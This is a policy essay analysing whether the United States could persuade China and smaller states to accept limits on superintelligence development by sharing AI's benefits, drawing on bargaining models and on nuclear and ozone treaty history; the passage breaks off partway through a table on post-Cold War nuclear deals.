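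Winning the race to superintelligence might be worth far more than any everyday benefit. If winning were worth 1,000 and the other numbers stayed the same, the laggard would accept the deal only if its chance of winning were below 2.5%. So everyday benefits might persuade a state that has almost no hope of winning, but China is seven to nine months behind and probably thinks its chances are much better than that.

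Sharing technology can sustain an agreement to stop research when cash payments can't. Suppose the laggard has a 20% chance of winning the race and agrees to stop in return for payments that cost the leader 15. After a few years without research, the laggard's chance falls to 5%. The leader would now lose only 10 by racing, so it stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will refuse the money from the start. If the leader shares its discoveries instead, the laggard doesn't fall further behind and can still threaten to resume the race.

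Stafford and Trager also find that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. The leader could hand over discoveries on fixed dates, which the laggard can check without seeing inside the leader's laboratories. If the leader caught the laggard cheating, the laggard would lose the deal. In the example with a 20% chance of winning, the deal is worth 5 more to the laggard than a race. A secret project that raised its chance of winning by one percentage point would be worth 1, so a one-in-five chance of getting caught would be enough to deter it. A project that added five points would be worth trying unless detection were certain. Larger secret projects therefore take a higher chance of detection to deter, but the largest are also known to be the easiest to find.

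However, this bargain is a non-proliferation deal rather than a ban, because the leader keeps working towards the breakthrough, which in the case of superintelligence might kill everyone. The leader must also be able to share useful technology without helping the laggard build the forbidden kind, but a better way to train a medical model may also work for a dangerous one. Economists have studied a similar problem with models in which two countries divide their resources between arms and ordinary goods. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* finds that a leader might refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to technology with military uses.

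Safety research is the easiest thing to share under these conditions, because the giver benefits when the recipient uses it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind the leader and faces the same hazards, but has only its own safety knowledge to reduce them. In one version, an agreement commits the follower to using the leader's safety research. In practice, a leader might give this research away without asking for anything in return, so sharing it is good policy but gives the leader little bargaining power.

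### Why money may not be enough

A rival that gives up its own AI programme has to worry about its security as well as its income. Suppose the leader's economy is worth $30 trillion and the rival's $20 trillion, roughly the American and Chinese figures today. AI then adds $60 trillion to the leader's economy, and the leader gives a third of the gain to its rival. The rival's economy doubles to $40 trillion, but the leader's grows to $70 trillion, so the rival falls from 67% of the leader's size to 57%. The leader would have to give away 40% of the gain to keep the old ratio.

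Even that might not reassure the rival, because money does not protect it from weapons that only the leader can build. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that ordinary benefits might not be enough if the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China could fear that the United States would abandon the deal and keep complete control of the technology, and might even attack American data centres to prevent this. The essay concludes that a state asking for such a large sacrifice may have to share power, for example by giving its rival military technology or "control rights" over its most advanced models.

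Power-sharing is much harder for the leading country to offer. If the United States gave China unmonitored access to its best models, it would spread the danger and lose its lead at once. Defensive technology, such as better protection against engineered diseases, would be safer to share, but it can also encourage a country to attack by giving it less to fear from retaliation. A veto over how the leader uses its most powerful systems would spread less technology, but it would protect the rival only if the leader could not run those systems without the rival's consent.

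Recent chip trade hints at how China might respond to benefits that leave it dependent. In January 2026 the Trump administration lifted its outright ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese buyers, subject to a 25% tax. By May the two sides had not completed any sales, and the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, testified that China's policy was an obstacle, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times. The United States had not asked for restraint in return, so this did not test a bargain, but it suggests that Beijing will sometimes turn down useful American technology, most likely because it wants its own chip industry.

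The United States has not decided what it wants from such trade either. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, predicts that Washington will end up somewhere between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly. That could be the worst position for securing restraint, because chips that the United States sells for cash cannot also serve as a reward for signing a treaty, and lifting controls that are easy to evade would give China little.

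### A joint laboratory

The most ambitious form of power-sharing would be to build advanced AI together. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment to the merged lab, which would hire the best researchers and own the world's largest stock of computing power. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would divide the computing power for running these models roughly equally, because a country with 10,000 times fewer copies of the same model would still be far weaker.

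Goldstein and Salib chose this design because they consider AI disarmament a "nonstarter". A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but giving up advanced AI means losing its civilian benefits as well as its military ones. Promising to share models would not work either, because each country could secretly develop a better one. Neither would have to worry about the other doing so if the joint laboratory were always ahead of everyone else.

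If OpenAI and DeepSeek merged and their governments split the combined computing power equally, the American side would give up nearly half of what it had, because OpenAI has more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek by the estimate cited earlier. A president would find that hard to defend unless the alternative looked much worse. China would also have to trust the arrangement. If most of the data centres were in America, the American government could seize them. Dividing them between the two countries would make a seizure less damaging, but it would also make it easier for either country to run a secret project.

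The proposal is quite strong as a way to prevent domination, because each country would already have the latest model if the other walked out. But it would do little to prevent a catastrophe if nobody knew how to control superintelligence, because the laboratory would combine the best researchers with the most chips and might build it sooner. Goldstein and Salib are probably right that there would be less pressure to cut corners once neither country feared losing. But the laboratory would still need a rule for when to stop, and both governments would want the benefits of continuing.

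A ban treaty could include a limited form of benefit-sharing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals for international laboratories, including a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. Researchers in such a laboratory could study alignment and build permitted medical systems during the halt, and the two governments could expand its work once they agreed that doing so was safe. By October 2026 Goldstein and Salib were themselves putting more weight on the threat to restrict trade. Negotiators can combine the two approaches, since a threat is more likely to succeed if the other side finds the alternative acceptable.

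### What smaller states might accept

Most countries have no serious AI programme to give up, so a much smaller share of the benefits should be enough to secure their restraint. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes that they join a coalition led by the United States and its allies. Its members would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits of safe AI, and prevent non-members from undermining either effort. The United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain, so they could refuse advanced chips and cloud computing to states that broke the rules.

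A member could choose among cheap access to advanced models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training for its own experts, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to lead in identifying their needs, partly because some developing countries feel let down by similar nuclear programmes. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) likewise combines economic redistribution and technology transfer with controls on dangerous capabilities.

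It is hard to give a member enough to make joining worthwhile without also giving it the means to leave. O'Keefe warns that a state might collect chips and model weights, then abandon the agreement and keep them. Reserving computing power for the state in another member's data centre avoids that problem but makes the state dependent on the host. A regional data centre controlled jointly by several members might be a reasonable compromise, since no single country could take the chips or cut off the others.

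Ordinary trade also limits what a coalition can demand in return for sharing benefits. Clare and colleagues point out that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded freely available models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models is falling fast. A government will not accept foreign inspectors in return for something it can already download. Scarce computing power is a better inducement than older models, at least while the coalition controls the chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a related proposal, under which states would have to restrict trade in AI products with countries that don't meet international standards.

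Small states already respond to offers of a share in AI's benefits. According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined the same American-led framework on AI within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. Neither had to stop any research, and both could hope for better access to American technology. They could also have turned to China, which offers technology with fewer conditions. If the United States and China agreed on a ban, they would compete less for such partners, and smaller states might get a worse deal than today.

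### What a ban leaves to share

Members of a treaty that bans superintelligence cannot receive profits from superintelligence while the ban lasts. The gains people promise come from three sources that differ greatly in value and timing.

Existing AI could be shared immediately. The MIRI draft lets people keep using it, and cheaper access could help poor countries considerably. But China has good models of its own, so an offer of slightly better ones would do little to persuade it to stop. New AI that the treaty permits, such as systems for drug discovery or industrial robots, could provide growing benefits during the ban. The size of those benefits depends on how much specialised systems can achieve, which Carlsmith suspects is less than their supporters hope. The parties would also have to check that the methods they shared did not help make AI more generally capable.

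The largest gains by far might come from a superintelligence that states build later, after they have learned to control it. A promise to share those gains would require no payment today, but the longer the delay, the less the promise is worth to the leaders who have to sign. Suppose that China's share would be worth 50 if it arrived now, and that its leaders discount the future by 5% a year. The promise is then worth about 39 today if the share arrives after a five-year halt, and about 19 if it arrives after a 20-year ban. If they think there is only a 50% chance that the United States will keep its promise, these figures fall to about 20 and 9. A share of superintelligence is a much better incentive for a short halt than for a ban that lasts decades.

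Promising a share of the benefits also makes the conditions for ending the halt more important. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that states which expect large benefits from AI should care more about accurate exit conditions, because they would gain more from lifting the limits safely. But they also have a stronger motive to believe that the danger has passed. A treaty could reduce this temptation by guaranteeing each party its share whenever development resumed, so that nobody gained by resuming first.

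Goldstein and Salib's objection that disarmament forfeits AI's benefits is strongest against a permanent ban, because a temporary halt mainly postpones the largest benefits and lets countries keep some of the smaller ones. A government that expects superintelligence to kill its people would not count even the delay as a real loss. The offer to share benefits matters most to governments that are unsure of the danger. For them, a few early and reliable benefits from permitted AI may be more persuasive than a promise of huge benefits in the 2040s.

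### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the best-known attempt to trade technology for restraint. States without nuclear weapons promise in Article II not to make or acquire them. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits all parties, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. Early American and Soviet drafts focused on stopping the spread of weapons. Other governments complained that this would permanently divide the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, so the superpowers strengthened the promise to share technology and added the promise to negotiate disarmament.

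Most non-nuclear states have kept their promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty has about 190 parties, and only North Korea has left it and built the bomb. But in the 1990s inspectors discovered that Iraq had a secret weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium, according to an Asterisk article by Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy.

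The nuclear powers' record of keeping their promises under the Non-Proliferation Treaty is more mixed. They and the IAEA have helped many countries build reactors and use nuclear medicine, though less than some recipients expected. On disarmament, the world had about 39,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature and about 70,000 by 1986. The number has since fallen to about 12,000, but no nuclear power that belongs to the treaty has given up its arsenal. A country that signs an AI treaty in return for promises about the distant future might expect similar treatment.

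In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, but sharing civilian technology may not explain much of this success. Robichaud emphasises security guarantees, export controls, pressure on violators and a growing norm against the bomb. The Pentagon forecast behind Kennedy's warning named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. All eight received some foreign nuclear help. China, India, Israel and South Africa built the bomb anyway, and none of them could rely on a superpower to defend it. Of the four that refrained, Australia, Japan and West Germany were American allies, while Sweden was neutral. Eight countries are too few to prove anything, but the pattern suggests that security guarantees mattered more than help with civilian nuclear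 technology.

This is discouraging for a deal with China, because the United States cannot offer its main rival the kind of protection it gives Japan. The nearest equivalent would be leaving China able to defend itself, which again means sharing power.

### Did civilian aid slow the bomb or speed it up?

The United States began sharing nuclear technology 15 years before the NPT. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace" to the United Nations, and American companies and agencies then supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. Recipients generally promised to use them peacefully, but inspections were weak at first. India used a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States to produce the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion.

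Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) tested whether India was typical by comparing countries year by year, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries with more agreements were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire the bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. But countries that had joined the NPT were less likely to start such programmes.

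Other studies suggest that the type of aid matters. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) examined the most sensitive help, such as weapon designs and uranium enrichment plants, and found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied aid from the IAEA. They found that countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle (producing and processing reactor fuel) were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

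These results may partly reflect which countries wanted aid. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries are interested in the bomb and that 18 of them seek civilian nuclear aid as a cover, while 40 of the other 80 seek it for electricity. Half of the interested countries start a weapons programme, with or without aid. About 16% of the countries with aid would then start one (9 of 58), compared with 2% of those without (1 of 42), even though the aid made no difference. Fuhrmann allowed for threats, wealth and other known influences, but nobody can fully measure a government's secret intentions. Fewer than 20 countries have seriously pursued the bomb by most counts, so a few unusual cases can also change the result.

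Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller argues that such programmes make weapons technically easier to build, but also attract scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions. Rebecca Gibbons adds in *Supply to Deny* (2020) that the prospect of receiving civilian nuclear technology persuaded some states to join the NPT, particularly after 1974, when most major suppliers began to make aid depend on joining non-proliferation agreements.

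The studies can be reconciled, because technology can make a weapon easier to build while the conditions attached to it make a government less willing to try. Atoms for Peace spread the technology first and tightened the conditions later, after India had used civilian nuclear assistance to build the device it tested in 1974. An AI treaty should set strict conditions before sharing technology, and it should be much more cautious about sharing chips and training methods than about giving access to finished applications. A training method is knowledge, so a recipient cannot return it, and inspectors cannot measure it as they can the material from an enrichment plant.

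### The fund that helped save the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is a clearer case of payment buying restraint. When governments agreed in 1987 to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, they gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out. Both expected to need many more refrigerators and saw no reason to pay for expensive substitutes when rich countries had done most of the damage.

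In 1990 governments meeting in London created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to safer chemicals. Rich countries agreed to provide $160 million over three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee, and a decision needs a majority of each group, so the donors cannot impose terms on their own.

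The fund also learned to tie payments to results. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million to end its production of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, in stages over about a decade. It paid each yearly instalment only after auditors had checked that production had fallen as promised. This limited how much China could gain by taking the money and breaking the deal. Some cheating still happened later. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

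An AI treaty could copy the payment by results and shared control of the Montreal Protocol's fund. Its own fund could cover the cost of registering chips, moving them into monitored buildings and hosting inspectors, and could provide computing power for permitted uses. These costs are measurable, so the model suits smaller states. It suits China less well, because China would mainly be giving up a chance at superintelligence, which has no market price and, unlike the chemicals once used in refrigerators, no safe substitute. Atmospheric emissions also exposed companies that broke the chemical ban, but a hidden training run releases little except heat.

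The Montreal Protocol combined its payments with restrictions on trade with countries outside the agreement, so a country could gain by joining and lose by refusing, as in Chips for Peace. Payment alone might have been enough for some governments, but we can't tell from the record how many.

### Offers that would test the idea

The United States could learn more about what China would accept in exchange for restraint by making a small, specific offer. It might offer China a fixed amount of computing power for medical research if both countries registered every large AI cluster on their territory. If China refused, negotiators could replace the computing power with a joint veto over some shared project and see whether the answer changed. If China accepted the second offer after refusing the first, that would be good evidence that it wants power more than benefits.

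A coalition could test the idea more systematically on smaller states. In return for the same inspections, it might offer some countries access to models, others reserved computing power, and a third group cash. If it assigned these offers by lot among similar countries, differences in how many joined and complied would show which benefits work, without the problem that makes the nuclear studies hard to interpret. Governments would have to stay in the scheme for several years, since many might sign for an initial reward and leave when inspections became inconvenient.

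Researchers could also estimate how much benefit a ban would leave to share. They could give some teams in medicine, energy and manufacturing the best general models, give others specialised systems that a treaty would allow, and compare the results. If the specialised systems delivered most of the gains, a ban would sacrifice much less of the benefit than Goldstein and Salib fear, and the leader could offer a rival something valuable from the first year. If they delivered only a small fraction, a long ban would have to rely almost entirely on fear.

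## Whether a state's lead makes its promises believable

An offer to share AI's benefits can persuade a state to show restraint only if that state expects to receive them. China would have to judge whether the United States would still share them once it had the best AI and perhaps overwhelming power. A large lead might make the promise easier to accept, because a state that is winning anyway has less need to lie and can be generous more easily, while its rival has few good alternatives. But a state that nobody can punish can also stop sharing whenever it likes. The figures in the next three examples are illustrative.

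### Offers that a leader does not need to make

Suppose China thinks it equally likely that American leaders mean well and that they would exploit a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose also that well-meaning leaders would offer to share AI's benefits 90% of the time. If exploitative leaders would make the same offer equally often, China learns nothing from an offer and should still see a 50% chance that American leaders mean well. If exploitative leaders would make it only 20% of the time, then in 100 such situations China could expect 45 sincere offers and 10 insincere ones. After receiving an offer, China should put the chance that American leaders mean well at 45 out of 55, or about 82%.

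A state's lead could make its promises more believable, because exploitative leaders would be less likely to bother making false ones. A state that needs its rival's signature has a reason to promise anything, whatever it intends, but a state that could develop advanced AI first without a treaty gains less by pretending. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* supports this reasoning indirectly. It describes a tension between getting another state to cooperate now and learning whether to trust it in the long run. If a government reliably rewards kindness and punishes hostility, even a hostile neighbour has reason to behave well, so good behaviour reveals little about the neighbour's intentions. Generosity from a state that doesn't fear punishment should reveal more.

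The effect also depends on how suspicious the follower was to begin with.

| China's belief in good intentions before the offer | After it, if exploitative leaders offer 90% of the time | If they offer 50% of the time | If they offer 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 64% | 82% |
| 20% | 20% | 31% | 53% |
| 10% | 10% | 17% | 33% |

Before any offer is made, China probably puts the chance that the United States would sincerely promise to share the benefits well below 50%. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, notes that the Trump administration's stated strategy is "to achieve global AI dominance", and that Anthropic has urged the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. A Chinese official who started at 10% would still think the offer was probably a trick, even if leaders who meant to exploit their lead would rarely make it.

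Leaders who plan to exploit a decisive advantage in AI might often offer the same gifts to reassure rivals as leaders who would show restraint. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that both kinds of leader want to avoid a preventive attack while they are still developing the technology, and that exploitative leaders gain more by avoiding one. Suppose an attack would do the United States 20 units of harm, and a decisive advantage would be worth 100 to exploitative leaders. Restrained leaders would then give up at most 20 to reassure China, but exploitative leaders would give up as much as 120. Any gift too large for exploitative leaders to offer would therefore also be too large for restrained leaders.

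So China can learn the most about the leading state's intentions from the offer when that state no longer fears an attack. By then, China may be unable to do much with what it has learned.

### Followers with poor alternatives

A follower that expects to lose the race may accept a promise it doubts. Let *w* be its chance of winning, *s* the share of the prize that the leader promises it, and *q* the probability it assigns to the leader keeping that promise. If losing the race is worth nothing, racing is worth *w* to the follower and accepting is worth *q* × *s*, so it gains by accepting if *q* is greater than *w*/*s*. With a 5% chance of winning and a promised share of 20%, it gains by accepting if it is more than 25% sure that the leader will keep the promise. With a 30% chance of winning, it would do better to race even if it were certain to receive the 20%.

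The danger of racing makes a deal more attractive. If racing has a 50% chance of killing everyone and the deal has none, racing is worth half as much. The follower with a 5% chance of winning then needs to be only 12.5% sure that the leader will keep its promise, and the one with a 30% chance would accept if it were 75% sure.

In this example, a lead reduces the trust a deal requires without making the leader more honest. But China probably rates its chances in a race well above 5%, and it may have options besides racing and signing. Ferguson suggests that Beijing could try to gain control of TSMC, the Taiwanese company whose factories give the United States much of its advantage in computing power, by asserting a right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. If Chinese leaders thought such a move gave them a 30% chance of coming out ahead, their poor prospects in an ordinary race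 would no longer matter.

### Promises that get cheaper as the leader gets richer

Economists often assume logarithmic utility, which means that doubling a person's wealth adds the same amount to well-being whether the person starts rich or poor. If the same holds for states, giving away 10 units of wealth reduces well-being by about 0.105 for a state with 100 units and by about 0.010, roughly a tenth as much, for a state with 1,000. Giving away 10% of its wealth reduces a state's well-being by about 0.105 however rich it is.

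A very rich leader might therefore keep a fixed promise out of mild goodwill. Suppose a gift of 10 raises a follower's wealth from 50 to 60, which adds about 0.182 units to its well-being. A leader with 100 would freely give that amount only if it cared at least 58% as much about the follower's well-being as about its own. A leader with 1,000 would need to care only about 5.5% as much. A leader that wanted the follower to be weak would still refuse.

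AI models seem even cheaper to share. A commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, points out that the owner of a model still has it after giving away a copy, so the United States could share each new one with China almost for free. However, running the copies still takes chips, and the main drawback for the United States would be losing its advantage.

Fixed sums have the same difficulty. A follower worried about its security wants to keep up with the leader, so it will ask for a percentage, which does not become easier to afford as the leader grows richer. A cheap gift is also weak evidence of good intentions, since an exploitative leader could easily afford it too. The low cost of giving is a good reason to expect a rich and moderately kind leader to aid poor countries, but a much weaker reason for China to give up its AI programme.

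### Why the leader may not pay

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things they could have divided. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies his answer to superintelligence. If Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville, both would do better to divide what is in dispute roughly 80 to 20 and avoid the destruction of war. They may fail because each hides its true strength, or because neither can bind itself to respect the division later. The essay argues that the inability to make binding promises is the more important reason, and that it creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds superintelligence.

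Commitment problems are worst when power shifts quickly. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power, including preventive wars and disputes over assets that affect future bargaining, such as the Golan Heights. An advanced AI programme is such an asset, because a state that gives one up has less to bargain with in every later negotiation.

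An invented example shows how this can prevent a deal that both sides want. Two states have 1 unit of wealth to divide each year for 11 years. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the wealth, and the follower now has a 40% chance of winning one. Fighting today is worth 0.4 × 0.8 × 11, or 3.52, to the follower. After a year, the leader's AI will cut the follower's chance of winning to 5%. From then on, the leader can keep the peace by paying the follower only 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.04, a year.

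Both states would prefer a permanent division that gave the follower 35% to a war. It would be worth 3.85 to the follower and 7.15 to the leader, which could expect only 5.28 from fighting. But the leader cannot bind itself to keep giving the follower 35%. Even if it handed over everything in the first year, the follower would get only 1 that year and 0.04 in each of the next ten, or 1.4 in all, so it would fight. If the leader's AI cut the follower's chance of victory only to 35%, the follower would get 2.8 over those ten later years, and the leader could prevent a war by giving it 0.72 in the first year.

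China's nuclear weapons may keep the real shift much smaller than in this example. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage will be possible, because the leading state would have to reduce the damage from a retaliatory attack to an acceptable level. But they add that rivals may fear such an advantage even if it never arrives, and the follower's fears are what matter for a promise.

#### When the government changes

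A promise can also fail because the people who made it leave office. Patell and Guest call this a "type shift", and note that a leader's own aims may also change as dominance comes within reach. In their model, a rival holds back from a preventive attack only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no greater than the harm the rival would suffer by attacking divided by the harm it would suffer under domination. If domination would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, the rival can tolerate a 10% chance. Suppose each American presidential election has a 5% chance of producing a government that would exploit its advantage. The chance that at least one of three elections does so is about 14%, which is above the rival's limit even if every president so far has been sincere.

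In the same model, the United States can still reassure a rival that is unsure of the danger. Suppose China thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get one, and a 40% chance that it would then exploit it. The combined risk is 12%. If American policy lowered the last figure to 30%, the combined risk would fall to 9%, below the 10% limit. Promises can therefore prevent a war without being fully believable, but they may have to be much more believable to persuade China to stop developing AI, since stopping would make China more vulnerable if the United States broke them.

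#### How large a lead is best?

As the lead grows, the follower needs less trust to accept a deal, but it also has less reason to trust the leader. Whether a larger lead makes the follower more likely to accept depends on which falls faster, the trust it needs or the trust it has. In this example, the leader again promises a 20% share, and the values for the follower's trust are guesses.

| American lead | China's chance of winning a race | Trust a deal requires | Trust China has | Result |
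|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | Impossible | 80% | China races |
| Moderate | 10% | 50% | 60% | China accepts |
| Overwhelming | 2% | 10% | 5% | China refuses |

With these numbers, a deal is possible only when the lead is moderate, much as in Stafford and Trager's model of sharing technology. If trust held steadier as the lead grew, a deal would be possible at any large lead. The argument that a lead makes promises more believable therefore depends on whether the leader can keep its promises credible as its power grows.

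### Strong states that tie their own hands

The United States has some history of restraining its own power to reassure weaker states. Ikenberry's *After Victory* examines the settlements after major wars and finds that powerful countries try to build stable, cooperative relations, with success depending on their ability to make commitments and restrain their own power. A victor knows that its advantage will fade, so it may give up some freedom now in return for rules that will still favour it later. Weaker states accept because they fear that the victor will otherwise dominate or abandon them. After 1945 the United States joined NATO, gave its allies a voice in joint institutions, and provided about $13 billion in aid through the Marshall Plan.

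Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises this work but doubts that "binding institutions" such as NATO and the World Trade Organization (WTO) explain as much as Ikenberry claims. A state strong enough to build an institution may also be strong enough to disable it. The United States helped found the WTO in 1995 but later blocked appointments to its appeals court until, in December 2019, the court could no longer hear new cases. The post-war settlement also bound the United States mostly to allies that shared an enemy, the Soviet Union, which stayed outside it. The settlement shows that a dominant state can keep promises for decades when it values the partnership, so it is better evidence for a coalition of democracies than for a deal with China.

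Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) concludes that rival states can reassure each other through costly signals if trustworthy states are willing to take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Kydd applies this idea to Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A Soviet leader could manage without those tanks if he wanted peace, but not if he planned to invade the West. In laboratory experiments described in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, such signals changed players' behaviour in the direction Kydd's theory predicts.

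The Soviet Union was falling behind, so Gorbachev's success does not show that a lead helps make promises believable, but it does show what the United States would have to give up. Money is a poor signal by Kydd's standard, since a would-be conqueror can spare it. Foreign control over some American data centres would be a better signal, because it would harm the United States little if it kept its promise and a great deal if it attacked.

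### The Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to give up a monopoly on a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb. In June 1946, when the country had about nine bombs, President Truman's representative, Bernard Baruch, told the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that America would get rid of them under a system of international control.

Most of the plan came from a report overseen that spring by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main scientific author. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage the world's uranium and thorium mines and every plant able to make material for bombs. Countries could still use nuclear technology for harmless purposes under licence. Oppenheimer and his colleagues doubted that inspectors could reliably tell a peaceful national plant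 from a military one. If no country could lawfully run such a plant, inspectors wouldn't need to judge its purpose, because its existence would be a violation.

Baruch added "swift and sure" punishment for violators, and insisted that no country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape it. The steps would come in this order:

1. Governments would agree on the treaty, set up the Authority and fix the punishments.
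2. The Authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and begin to take control of the mines and plants.
3. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages as these controls took effect.
4. Once the whole system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

Baruch gave no dates for any of this, and the United States would judge for itself whether the controls were good enough to go on to the next step.

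#### The Soviet answer

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban's entry into force. They would discuss controls separately and keep their vetoes. Gromyko offered no international inspections at that point, and the limited ones the Soviet Union accepted in 1947 fell far short of what the Americans wanted.

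Soviet officials had several objections to the American plan. The Authority would run large parts of Soviet industry, and countries friendly to the United States would probably hold most of its votes. Its surveys would reveal the location of Soviet mines and secret sites while the Americans still had their bombs. And if the United States decided at the last step that the controls were inadequate, the Soviet Union would already have opened its territory and stopped its own project.

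American leaders had the same fear in reverse. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without any way to detect a secret Soviet programme. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, and the talks produced no agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

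#### What the American lead did

The offer was weak evidence of American good faith, even though the United States did not need Soviet permission to keep its monopoly. An exploitative America could have made the same proposal, learned where Soviet uranium was, and found an excuse to keep its bombs. Even if it had destroyed them, it would still have known how to build more. It also did not help that the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, the first 17 days after Baruch's speech.

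The Soviet Union also had a better alternative than many Americans realised. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, spies had supplied details of the American design, and the first Soviet reactor started up within days of the December vote. Yet General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought that Soviet scientists might need as long as 20 years to succeed. A leading state can misjudge how weak its rival is, and the rival will use its own estimate of its chances to decide whether a promise is worth accepting.

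America's treatment of Britain was another reason for doubt. In September 1944 President Roosevelt promised Winston Churchill that their countries would continue full cooperation on atomic energy after Japan's defeat, unless both agreed to stop. Roosevelt died seven months later. In August 1946 Truman signed an act of Congress that forbade officials to share nuclear secrets with any country, including Britain. Many members of Congress had not known of the promise, which Roosevelt had made in secret. A change of government and a nuclear monopoly had been enough for the United States to break a promise to its closest ally. It resumed full cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had built its own atomic and hydrogen bombs.

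#### Why historians think it failed

David Holloway, in a 1994 history of the Soviet bomb based partly on Russian sources, argues that Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans had offered. Barton Bernstein blames both governments, since neither would take the risks the other required. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko stress Soviet atomic spying, which became public in February 1946 and made American leaders less willing to trust Moscow. Critics at the time, including Acheson, objected to Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto punishments. They thought punishing a great power would mean war whether or not it had a veto, so the demand added little security and gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse.

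These explanations are compatible. Baruch's terms were poor, but Stalin had decided to build a bomb ten months earlier, so better terms would probably not have persuaded him. The case counts against the idea that a lead alone makes an offer believable, but it is weaker evidence about how a less determined rival would respond to a more generous offer.

Ferguson compares America's current lead in AI to its earlier nuclear monopoly, but hopes for a different result. He writes that the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up, whereas China needs to discuss them now because it is behind and vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it responded by speeding up its own bomb program. Ferguson also thinks today's American leaders show far less restraint than Truman's administration did, which should make their promises harder to believe. The better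 reason for hope is that superintelligence might kill the people who control it, a danger Stalin did not face from his own bomb.

### Three promises made for nuclear restraint

After the Cold War, the United States was much stronger than any of the countries it wanted to keep from having nuclear weapons. It made or joined three well-known deals with them.

| Deal | What the weaker state did | What it was to receive | How the deal ended |
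|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed Framework with North Korea, October 1994 | Froze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant | Two civilian reactors by 2003, fuel oil, and steps towards normal relations | Collapsed in 2002–03 |
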